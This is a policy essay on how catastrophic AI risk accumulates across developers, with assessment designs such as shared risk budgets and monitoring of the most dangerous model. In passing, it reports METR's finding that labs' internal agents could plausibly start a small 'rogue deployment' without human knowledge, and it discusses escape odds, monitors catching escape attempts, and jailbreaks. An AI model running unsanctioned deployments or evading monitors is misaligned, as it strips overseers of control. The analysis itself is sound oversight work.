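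### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. This tightens the policy less than it seems to. In the old policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and the clause was an exception to that promise. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

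Anthropic describes this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on with weak ones, the careless developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Unlike the maximum rule, this argument relies on the claim that a careful developer makes the world safer by being at the frontier. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and any developer that considers itself careful can say the same.

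The policy contains commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already had a section for them. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The right-hand column below gives what the maximum rule implies about misuse.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Value of Anthropic's own safeguards |
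|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead | High, because its model sets the maximum |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary | High, because a lapse would make it the weakest link |
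| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay | Low, because misusers can go to the competitor |

The old clause let Anthropic do less when a competitor was careless, whereas the new commitments require it to do more when competitors are careful or far behind, which is when its own effort matters most. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

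The industry is probably in the bottom row. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late November 2026 that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Clear evidence of a lasting lead would therefore be rare, and strong evidence about every competitor would be rarer. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

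Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even when it isn't obliged to. In the November announcement, Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

These commitments may soon matter in practice. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

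If Anthropic judges industry-wide AI risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly because others' models would pose much of that risk anyway, its published Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits, and describe its efforts to secure regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. The think tank GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, sees these reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's total risk unacceptable.

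### What a company would have to verify

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a competitor needs to know that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. GovAI finds that the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this.

A company that overestimates a competitor's model may relax its safeguards without good reason. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections without being sure whether the model needed them. The automated-research threshold is even harder to assess. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, the level at which the threshold can apply. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from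 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR had extensive access to non-public data, whereas a competitor usually has to rely on published reports and press releases, which may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that it cannot compare with its own.

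Safeguards are even harder for outsiders to assess. Developers keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a model's behaviour does not reveal every measure taken before its release. Two companies may train their models to refuse dangerous requests by different methods that work equally well. GovAI thinks companies lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly judge whether a competitor's are equivalent.

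To show that the total risk would barely change, a company would have to say how large a change is too large. OpenAI's clause refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old clause to a "small" increase, but neither gives a figure. The company would also need to work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without going over that limit.

If a company has an 80% chance of answering each of the three questions correctly, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of answering all three correctly. A mistake also becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If there are ten careful competitors and the company has a 5% chance of wrongly judging each one to be careless, the chance that it finds at least one false excuse is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. GovAI also warns that bias and competitive pressure may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate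 their competitors'.

Companies could reduce these errors by sharing information. GovAI notes that some have already collaborated to evaluate one another's models. But the developers most likely to be careless may also be the least likely to cooperate.

### Before AI or after it

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

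Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe was 0.1% with 2023 technology, is 1% with today's models, and would be 1.1% with a new model. The new model adds 1 percentage point to the pre-AI baseline of 0.1% but only 0.1 points to the post-AI baseline of 1%. Under a limit of 0.5 points, the model would fail against the pre-AI baseline and pass against the post-AI one, with the same test results.

Both figures are correct. The 0.1 points are the risk a developer would prevent by not releasing the model, and the full point is how much more dangerous the world will be than it was in 2023. The problem arises when a developer uses the smaller figure to reassure people about the total increase. The paper warns that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the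 risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it is too high.

A single framework can use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors. In June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models with a fixed 2023 baseline to measure how dangerous they were before safeguards, and considered competitors when deciding which safeguards to require. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons still refers to what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic makes the comparison with competitors later, when it explains why it is going ahead.

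### A ratchet

Suppose developers may release any model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. If the first model has a danger level of 1 and every later release goes up to the limit, the level after n more releases is 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases | Most dangerous model | Sum over all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 64 |

After 20 releases, the most dangerous model is 6.7 times as dangerous as the first, even though every release passed. If the rule had instead barred any model from exceeding the starting level by more than 50%, the fifth release would have failed.

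This growth does not come from adding risk across models. Adding the risk of all 21 models would give a total of 64. Under the maximum rule the total is 6.7, and it would stay at 6.7 even if every earlier model disappeared. An assessor could therefore reject addition and still miss a large rise in risk, because the baseline moves up with each release.

Risk ratchets up faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise the level of risk by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month, but a company that looks only at its own contribution counts about a tenth of that increase.

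A developer can also get around the test by taking smaller steps. A model 33% more dangerous than anything available would fail, but three successive releases that each add 10% would reach the same level. The critic in the April 2026 debate about marginal risk made this point and suggested that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, though he had not seen anyone propose one. If the level could rise by no more than 10% a year across the whole industry, it would be at most 21% higher after two years, however many models companies released. Amodei's November 2026 proposals for legislation, which include mandatory risk assessments and measures to control the pace of AI development, come close to this idea.

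Forbidding any increase in risk wouldn't necessarily stop risk from building up. If tests can't distinguish two models whose danger differs by less than 10%, a developer can honestly report no meaningful difference twenty times in a row, even if each model is slightly more dangerous than the last. Google DeepMind's wording, which compares models by whether their capabilities are "meaningfully different", is open to this problem.

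The example leaves out improvements in defence. If better defences made every existing model about 9% less dangerous between one release and the next, they would cancel the 10% steps, and a baseline fixed in 2023 would exaggerate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum similarly criticises fixed standards because real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Real assessments also have no agreed scale on which one model is "10% more dangerous" than another. The 6.7 therefore illustrates how the ratchet works and is not an estimate.

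### Risk creep and races to the bottom

The Forum calls this problem "risk creep". Several models each add a small amount of risk without crossing a threshold alone, and the increases compound into significant growth in risk. All six companies in the table belonged to the Forum, and it described this main weakness of their approach four months before GovAI did. The Forum left open the choice between fixed and moving baselines. One remedy it mentions is for developers to commit to standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same.

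GovAI distinguishes a gradual erosion of standards from a sudden one. In the gradual case, which it compares to a frog in slowly heating water, each company reasonably decides to lower its safeguards a little, and nobody notices the combined reduction. In the sudden case, one company abandons its safeguards, and the others quickly lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

The sudden case can do lasting damage even if the maximum rule is correct. Suppose five companies each have a model with a capability of 10 and safeguards that limit misusers to 3. One company drops its safeguards, so misusers can get all 10 from its model. The other four relax theirs until misusers can get 9. Their safeguards are still stronger than the first company's, and the maximum is still 10, so they haven't raised the risk. A year later, a court forces the first company to restore its safeguards. The maximum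 falls only to 9, but it would have fallen to 3 if the other four had kept their original safeguards.

OpenAI's clause, as GovAI reprints it, sets conditions for lowering safeguards but none for restoring them. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, so outsiders could at least see the change and press for its reversal. This helps less when safeguards erode gradually than when they erode suddenly, because each step may seem too small to announce.

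One company's rules can also affect how another company's rules apply. GovAI notes that Meta weighs a model's benefits against its risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, and may therefore accept weaker safeguards. Other companies could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards, without having made the same judgement about benefits.

### Comparisons in transport and law

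Transport regulators in Europe also compare new systems with existing ones, but with the opposite effect. GovAI cites the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In terms of the ratchet, each step may multiply the danger by at most 1, so after twenty new systems the state of the art is no more dangerous than at the start.

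The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the step. Suppose three railway systems have 1, 2 and 5 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and regulators treat the safest as the state of the art. GAMAB would then require a fourth system to have no more than 1. A clause that uses the least careful competitor as its baseline would compare the fourth system with the one that has 5. GovAI remarks that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

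GAMAB stops the safety standard from slipping, but it doesn't limit total risk either. A new railway that is exactly as safe as the existing ones still adds accidents, unless it takes passengers from a more dangerous form of transport.

GovAI finds some precedent for the developers' reasoning in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from another may seem relatively low. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories work under strict government oversight. Even in biosecurity, the reasoning applies better to the spread of knowledge than to accidents, since each new laboratory can have its own leak.

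The law may not accept "it would have happened anyway" as a defence, as GovAI illustrates with the example of five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to kill the worker. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have occurred without their conduct. When several defendants each did enough damage, that test can excuse all of them, so some legal systems drop it. Meta's rule resembles the usual test, because a model counts as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without it. If two developers each have a model that is enough for an attack, neither model is essential, so neither would count as critical.

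GovAI thinks the legal danger may be greatest for a company that recognises a risk, installs safeguards, and later weakens them because a competitor has weakened its own. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. This is likely to come up where several models contribute to harming the same person, for example by creating intimate images without consent. GovAI does not offer a full legal analysis, and the argument may be hard to apply to a catastrophe with millions of victims and no clear record of which models the attackers used.

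GovAI thinks Commitment 6 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, appears to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to secure its own. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote GovAI's brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. GovAI finds it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety mitigations under Commitment 5. If GovAI is right, the Code gives its clearest permission where the maximum rule is best supported, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one.

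## Choosing an assessment design for each way risk accumulates

A company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker has assumed that the maximum rule holds. Assessors assume some rule too, whenever they add risks up or examine one model at a time. They can check the assumption for a particular risk by imagining a change in the world's AI models and asking how the total would respond. (All the figures in this section's worked examples are invented.)

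### Four thought experiments

- Removal: one model disappears, along with every copy of it.
- Copying: a second company starts running an identical copy of a model and gives it as much work as the original has.
- Splitting: half of a model's users move to an identical copy at a second company, so total use stays the same.
- Doubling: twice as many people get hold of a model, and nobody trains a new one.

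Each rule predicts a different pattern of changes in the total risk.

| Rule | Removal | Copying | Splitting | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Falls by about that model's own risk | Rises by about the original's risk | Rises by about the original's risk | No change |
| Common cause | Barely falls | Barely rises | Barely rises | No change |
| Maximum | Falls only if the model was the most dangerous, and then to the level of the next | No change | No change | No change |
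| Spread | Falls if its holders have no substitute | Rises only if the copy reaches new people | No change | Nearly doubles while the risk is small |
| Interaction | Can fall by more than the model's stand-alone risk | Can rise by more than the copy's stand-alone risk | Changes if different copies now meet | Rises if more copies now meet |
| Shared capacity | Falls by the use that doesn't move to other models | Rises with the added use | No change | Rises with the added use, steeply near the limit |

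The table has no row for the additive rule because other rows cover it. When each model has a small chance of causing the same catastrophe, adding the chances gives nearly the same result as treating them as independent. When harm grows with use, as with bad medical advice, the additive rule matches shared capacity without the steep part of the curve.

Copying and splitting are most informative when assessed together, because both add a model but only copying adds use. If total risk would rise equally in both cases, it depends on how many models companies run separately. If it would rise only with copying, it depends on how much people use AI.

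The risk of losing control is usually only partly shared between a model and its copy, because both have the same flaws from training but their operators make different mistakes. If each has a 1% chance of escaping on its own, an assessor who puts the combined risk at 1.5% is assuming a 50% chance that the copy escapes if the original does.

Common cause and the maximum rule predict nearly the same results in all four cases. To tell them apart, an assessor can ask whether one model's failure would be evidence that the others are unsafe. With a common cause, it would be strong evidence. Under the maximum rule, a terrorist's success with the most dangerous model is no reason to think a weaker one would have been enough.

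Companies sometimes run the removal experiment by accident, when a service goes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, looked at a Reddit community for users of AI companions. During one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times its hourly average, and many posts made during outages described anxiety, disrupted sleep or other signs of withdrawal. Users would have had less reason to complain if they had switched to another companion. But outages are short, and the post count misses people who switched without posting.

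### Matching the assessment to the rule

| Rule | Assessment that fits | What it measures | Who would need which data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A risk budget divided among developers | Each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe | A regulator, with every developer's risk estimate |
| Common cause | A check of the methods that developers share | How often one fault defeats several models | An outside tester, with training and safeguard details from every developer |
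| Maximum | A watch on the most dangerous model within reach, with safeguards raised jointly | Accessible capability | A testing body, with access to all leading models |
| Spread | A release decision that counts holders | How many people could run the model unobserved, and for how long | The developer, with figures from hosting companies and advice on defences from governments |
| Interaction | Joint tests of systems in contact | Risk beyond what the stand-alone tests predict | Operators of shared platforms, with models from several developers |
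| Shared capacity | Monitoring, with a limit on total use | Spare capacity and the load on it | Whoever runs the capacity, with usage figures from every developer |

### A shared risk budget

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% yearly chance that at least one of five developers loses control of a model. If their failures are independent, each developer can have a yearly risk of up to 0.2%, because 1 − 0.998⁵ is 1.0%. If all the models would fail under the same circumstances, the total risk equals that of the riskiest model, so each developer can have a yearly risk of up to 1%.

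| Limit for each developer | Total if failures are independent | Total if only the worst counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 1% |

If a regulator assumes complete overlap and allows each developer a 1% risk, but the risks are independent, the total is 4.9%. If a regulator assumes independence and allows 0.2% each, but the risks overlap completely, each limit is five times as strict as necessary, which costs money and delays useful models. The first mistake is worse, because a regulator can relax a strict limit once evidence of overlap comes in, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. A regulator who thought independence and complete overlap equally likely could also compromise at about 0.33% each. The total would then be 1.7% under independence and 0.33% under complete overlap, which averages 1%.

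Suppose one of the five developers ignores the budget and runs a 2% risk while the others keep to 0.2%. If failures are independent, the total is 2.8%, and it would still be 2% if the other four cut their risks to zero. Their restraint still helps, since the total would be 5.9% if they each ran a 1% risk. If only the largest risk counts, the total is 2% whether the others run 0.2% or 1%. When failures are independent, the other four can make up for a smaller overrun. If one developer's risk is 0.6%, they can keep the total at 1% by halving their own risks to 0.1%.

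The budget's main weakness is that developers can't yet estimate the numbers it needs. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, five developers who honestly report 0.2% might together pose anything from 0.3% to 3%. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage artificially low estimates. A shared budget would strengthen that incentive, because a company that reports less risk would have room in the budget for a more capable model.

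One way round this is to turn each share into something testers can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes pairs of indicators, one for the risk (such as a model's score on certain tasks) and one for the safeguards. A 0.2% share might then become a rule that any model above a given score needs monitoring that catches 99 of every 100 escape attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says developers should justify each pair with a model of how the harm would occur. It adds that a company that states no tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then find that tolerance hard to scrutinise.

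Each developer would also have to divide its share among kinds of risk, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Developers rarely add up these risks even for their own models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that under existing frameworks each risk is mostly accepted or rejected separately, and that criteria for the combined risk are often missing or only implied.

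In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) work out a budget only for a single AI system. They treat its risk as approximately the sum of three parts, from its datasets, hardware and models, and set an acceptable limit for each. They present the sum as a convenient way to allocate risk and do not claim that the parts are independent. Even for one system, they have to infer the parts from its behaviour because they can't observe its risk directly.

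Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, avoids probabilities by borrowing from bank regulation. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to require larger financial buffers from banks with riskier assets, and to watch for risks building up across the whole sector. Mehta would give each model that a company uses internally a score:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

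Reach is the share of downstream systems and users that the model could affect. A model with a higher score would need stronger safeguards, and fast growth in the leading companies' combined scores would help trigger tighter controls on those companies.

Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. If every system doubled its reach, no score would change, so the combined score could miss an increase in risk. Mehta partly makes up for this by also tracking benchmark trends and dangerous-capability test results.

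### The most dangerous model and the people who hold it

Under the maximum rule, a testing body would measure how much each leading model could help misusers, then identify the model that would help most with each kind of attack. This requires only ranking the models, which is easier than estimating probabilities. Developers would then coordinate to raise their safeguards, starting with the most dangerous model, because strengthening the others first would do little to reduce the risk.

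The plan fails if the most dangerous model has open weights, because nobody can then strengthen its safeguards and defenders can only use monitoring to learn what to prepare for. Monitoring also goes wrong if attackers combine several models, or if a developer keeps a dangerous model away from the testers. It has to be frequent too, because models are improving quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that it doubled every few months and that the pace had quickened.

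When risk comes from a model's spread, release is the decisive moment, because a developer can't withdraw published weights. An assessor should estimate how many people will be able to run the model over its whole useful life. Suppose 100 people can run it unobserved in the first year, and the number doubles each year as hardware gets cheaper. Over three years, that adds up to 700 holder-years (one holder-year is one person able to run the model for one year). If each holder-year carries an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the three-year risk is 6.8%. An assessor who assumed the number would stay at 100 would get 3%.

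The count of holders can be too high or too low. Hosting companies know how often people download a model, but many of those people never run it, and one person can pass it on to a hundred others. The chance per holder is even harder to estimate, and a developer is poorly placed to judge it because it depends on criminals' intentions and the state of public defences.

### Contact, capacities and common methods

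There are too many possible combinations of AI systems to test them all, so joint tests for interaction should cover the systems that actually encounter each other in use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers a partial model for finding them. It classified more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use financial tools, and found that new ones increasingly let the AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. A similar survey could show where agents from different companies trade against each other or edit the same files. Testers would then compare the combined risk with each system's stand-alone risk. They could still miss an interaction that appears only at a scale too large to simulate, or one that begins when a company connects its agents to something new.

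For a shared capacity, the assessor monitors the capacity and limits the total load on it from all models. For the hypothetical software maintainers who can handle 21 reports a week, a limit of 16 a week across all scanning tools would keep the average delay at 1.4 days, however many companies shared the allowance. Maintainers could enforce this themselves by closing their inbox at 16, but they might then turn away an important report. The design does not work for capacities that have no agreed unit, such as human influence over governments.

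A check for common causes begins with a list of what developers share, such as training methods, data and monitoring tools. Testers then try the same attack or look for the same flaw in every company's model. This requires no probability estimates, and developers can use the results immediately. In Mehta's example, someone discovers a jailbreak in one company's agents, and it also works on similar agents elsewhere before any single company's review can respond. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive such reports and pass them to a working group with a response already prepared.

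Insurers have a financial reason to care about accumulated risk, since one event that hits many customers can ruin them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sorts such events into dependence on a single provider or tool, correlated losses from one outside trigger, and harm from interactions between agents. It notes that most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup from another provider. A backup protects them if one provider's models fail, but not if an attack poisons every developer's training data or a jailbreak works on all models. Insurers' figures would need careful handling, because losses can rise without any increase in harm. For example, one court ruling that expands AI companies' liability could raise losses for many customers at once.

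A check of common methods finds only the faults that someone thought to look for. If the testers have the same blind spot as the developers, they will report no problems.

### Assessments that already look beyond one model

Most independent assessments still cover one developer at a time. For example, METR's *Featured Research* page lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a test of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Such audits can supply one company's figure for a risk budget, but they can't show how risks from different companies combine.

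METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it hard to shut down.

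Because METR examined four companies in the same month, it was well placed to detect common causes, such as similar misbehaviour or similar gaps in monitoring. If it had estimated each company's risk, it could also have applied the independence rule. But METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and any of them could have left the project without the public knowing. If the most worrying company had left, the others would have looked safer than the industry as a whole. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

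The European Union has more formal authority. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The duties apply to each model separately, but evidence from many developers reaches the same officials, who could use it to look for common causes or identify the most dangerous model. They would see less evidence about loss of control, since Mehta notes that tools companies build only for their own use remain largely outside any formal regime.

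The *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closest to the monitoring that the maximum rule calls for. It draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems, and its charts show the best result so far at each date, whichever company's model achieved it. It also tracks how quickly capabilities spread, estimating that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. The researchers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested, but experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier.

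Those results don't yet rank models by accessible capability. The report presents its capability charts and safeguard tests separately and doesn't name models or companies, so readers can't tell which model has the highest accessible capability. Some of its surveys count use across all models, which is the measure needed to assess a shared capacity. In one, 33% of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

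The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers the whole field, and more than 100 specialists contributed to it. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, it sets out scenarios and forecasts but makes no specific policy recommendations. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, says in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that it is meant to give decision-makers rigorous evidence. A review like this could bring together evidence for any of the accumulation rules, including gradual damage that no single developer would notice, but it can't detect a rule that nobody has studied yet.

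Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. Because the experts judge each risk as a whole, their estimates need no rule for how risk accumulates, but a regulator couldn't use them to work out how much of the total any one developer should remove.

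### Risk models in which every attacker uses AI

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine cyberattack models that break risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives the expected damage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate this damage first for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, then for one where they use it. Experts supply the second set of figures by judging, for instance, how likely an attack would be to succeed if an AI model could do tasks up to a given difficulty.

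In their nine risk models, Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker uses AI and has full access to its dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. For current AI, they used the best available score on each of two tests, and these scores came from different companies' models. Their attacker therefore uses the best AI model for each step, so the maximum rule applies at each step. The number of attackers and attempts then accounts for spread.

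Analysts can't use these models to test whether the maximum rule holds, because the models assume it. But they could run the removal experiment by replacing the best score with the second best and measuring how far the expected damage falls. A small fall would mean that one developer's safeguards achieve little alone. The method also allows a mixture of AI models with different capabilities, so analysts could relax the assumption that every attacker has the best one.

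Other rules fit the method less easily. It can represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, by making the steps that skill affects depend on one shared factor. It treats alternative routes to an attack as independent unless they share steps. It also doesn't capture that more people will probably attack if success becomes easier, which is an interaction between two of the four quantities. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for harms that build up gradually, such as labour market disruption.

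The estimates are rough. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the study, and the nine who took part all gave estimates for one kind of ransomware attack. Language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack. Both groups gave estimates for the ransomware attack, and the human experts expected much larger increases in damage, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. That gap is wider than the fivefold difference between the two rules in the budget example.

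### Objections

The most common objection is that the data don't exist. This is a serious problem for a risk budget but a smaller one for other designs. Checking for common methods requires no probabilities, and monitoring the most dangerous model requires only a ranking. If one developer is much riskier than the rest, a regulator also doesn't need to know how far failures overlap, because the total risk will be close to that developer's under any rule that leaves out interaction. Murray and colleagues argue that rough numbers are useful even now, because publishing them lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

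A second objection is that nobody has authority over every developer. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI run the clearinghouse in the United States, but notes that neither agency can currently require reports of AI incidents, so the clearinghouse would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta's longer-term model is the Basel Committee, which sets bank standards that each country's supervisor then applies. Political support for such rules can shift even in finance, where US regulators tightened their process for designating systemically important institutions in 2023 and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that.

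Partial coverage weakens some designs more than others. Under the maximum rule, one careless company that doesn't take part can make a joint effort nearly worthless, at least until its model falls behind. If the risks are independent, the participants still remove their own share of the risk. A check of common methods helps every participant, because a company that finds a flaw in its training can fix it whatever its competitors do.

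Competition law is a third obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. Five developers who met to divide a risk budget would in effect be agreeing on which models each could release. The problem is smaller if a regulator sets the shares. Agreeing on minimum safeguards is also easier to defend, because companies can still compete on everything else, though large ones might favour a minimum that small ones can't afford. Mehta would tie requirements to a company's capabilities and reach, partly to spare small and open-source projects. Sharing data is easier to arrange. The four companies in METR's project gave METR private information, and each decided which parts METR could publish.

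For loss of control among a handful of developers, a strict limit on every model largely removes the need to know how risk accumulates, provided that assessors estimate each model's risk in a world that contains the others. If no model may pose more than a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe, five models together pose at most 0.05%, however their failures overlap. A regulator who tolerates a 1% yearly chance could then ignore the accumulation rule.

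The argument weakens as the number of sources grows. If 1,000 people alter and run their own copies of an open-weight model, and each copy just meets the limit, the total could approach 10%. A limit on each model also doesn't stop many individually harmless models from overloading a capacity together. No current test can distinguish a 0.01% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. If the true chance were 0.1% per model, five models would together pose at most 0.5%, but twenty could pose 2%, twice what the regulator tolerates.
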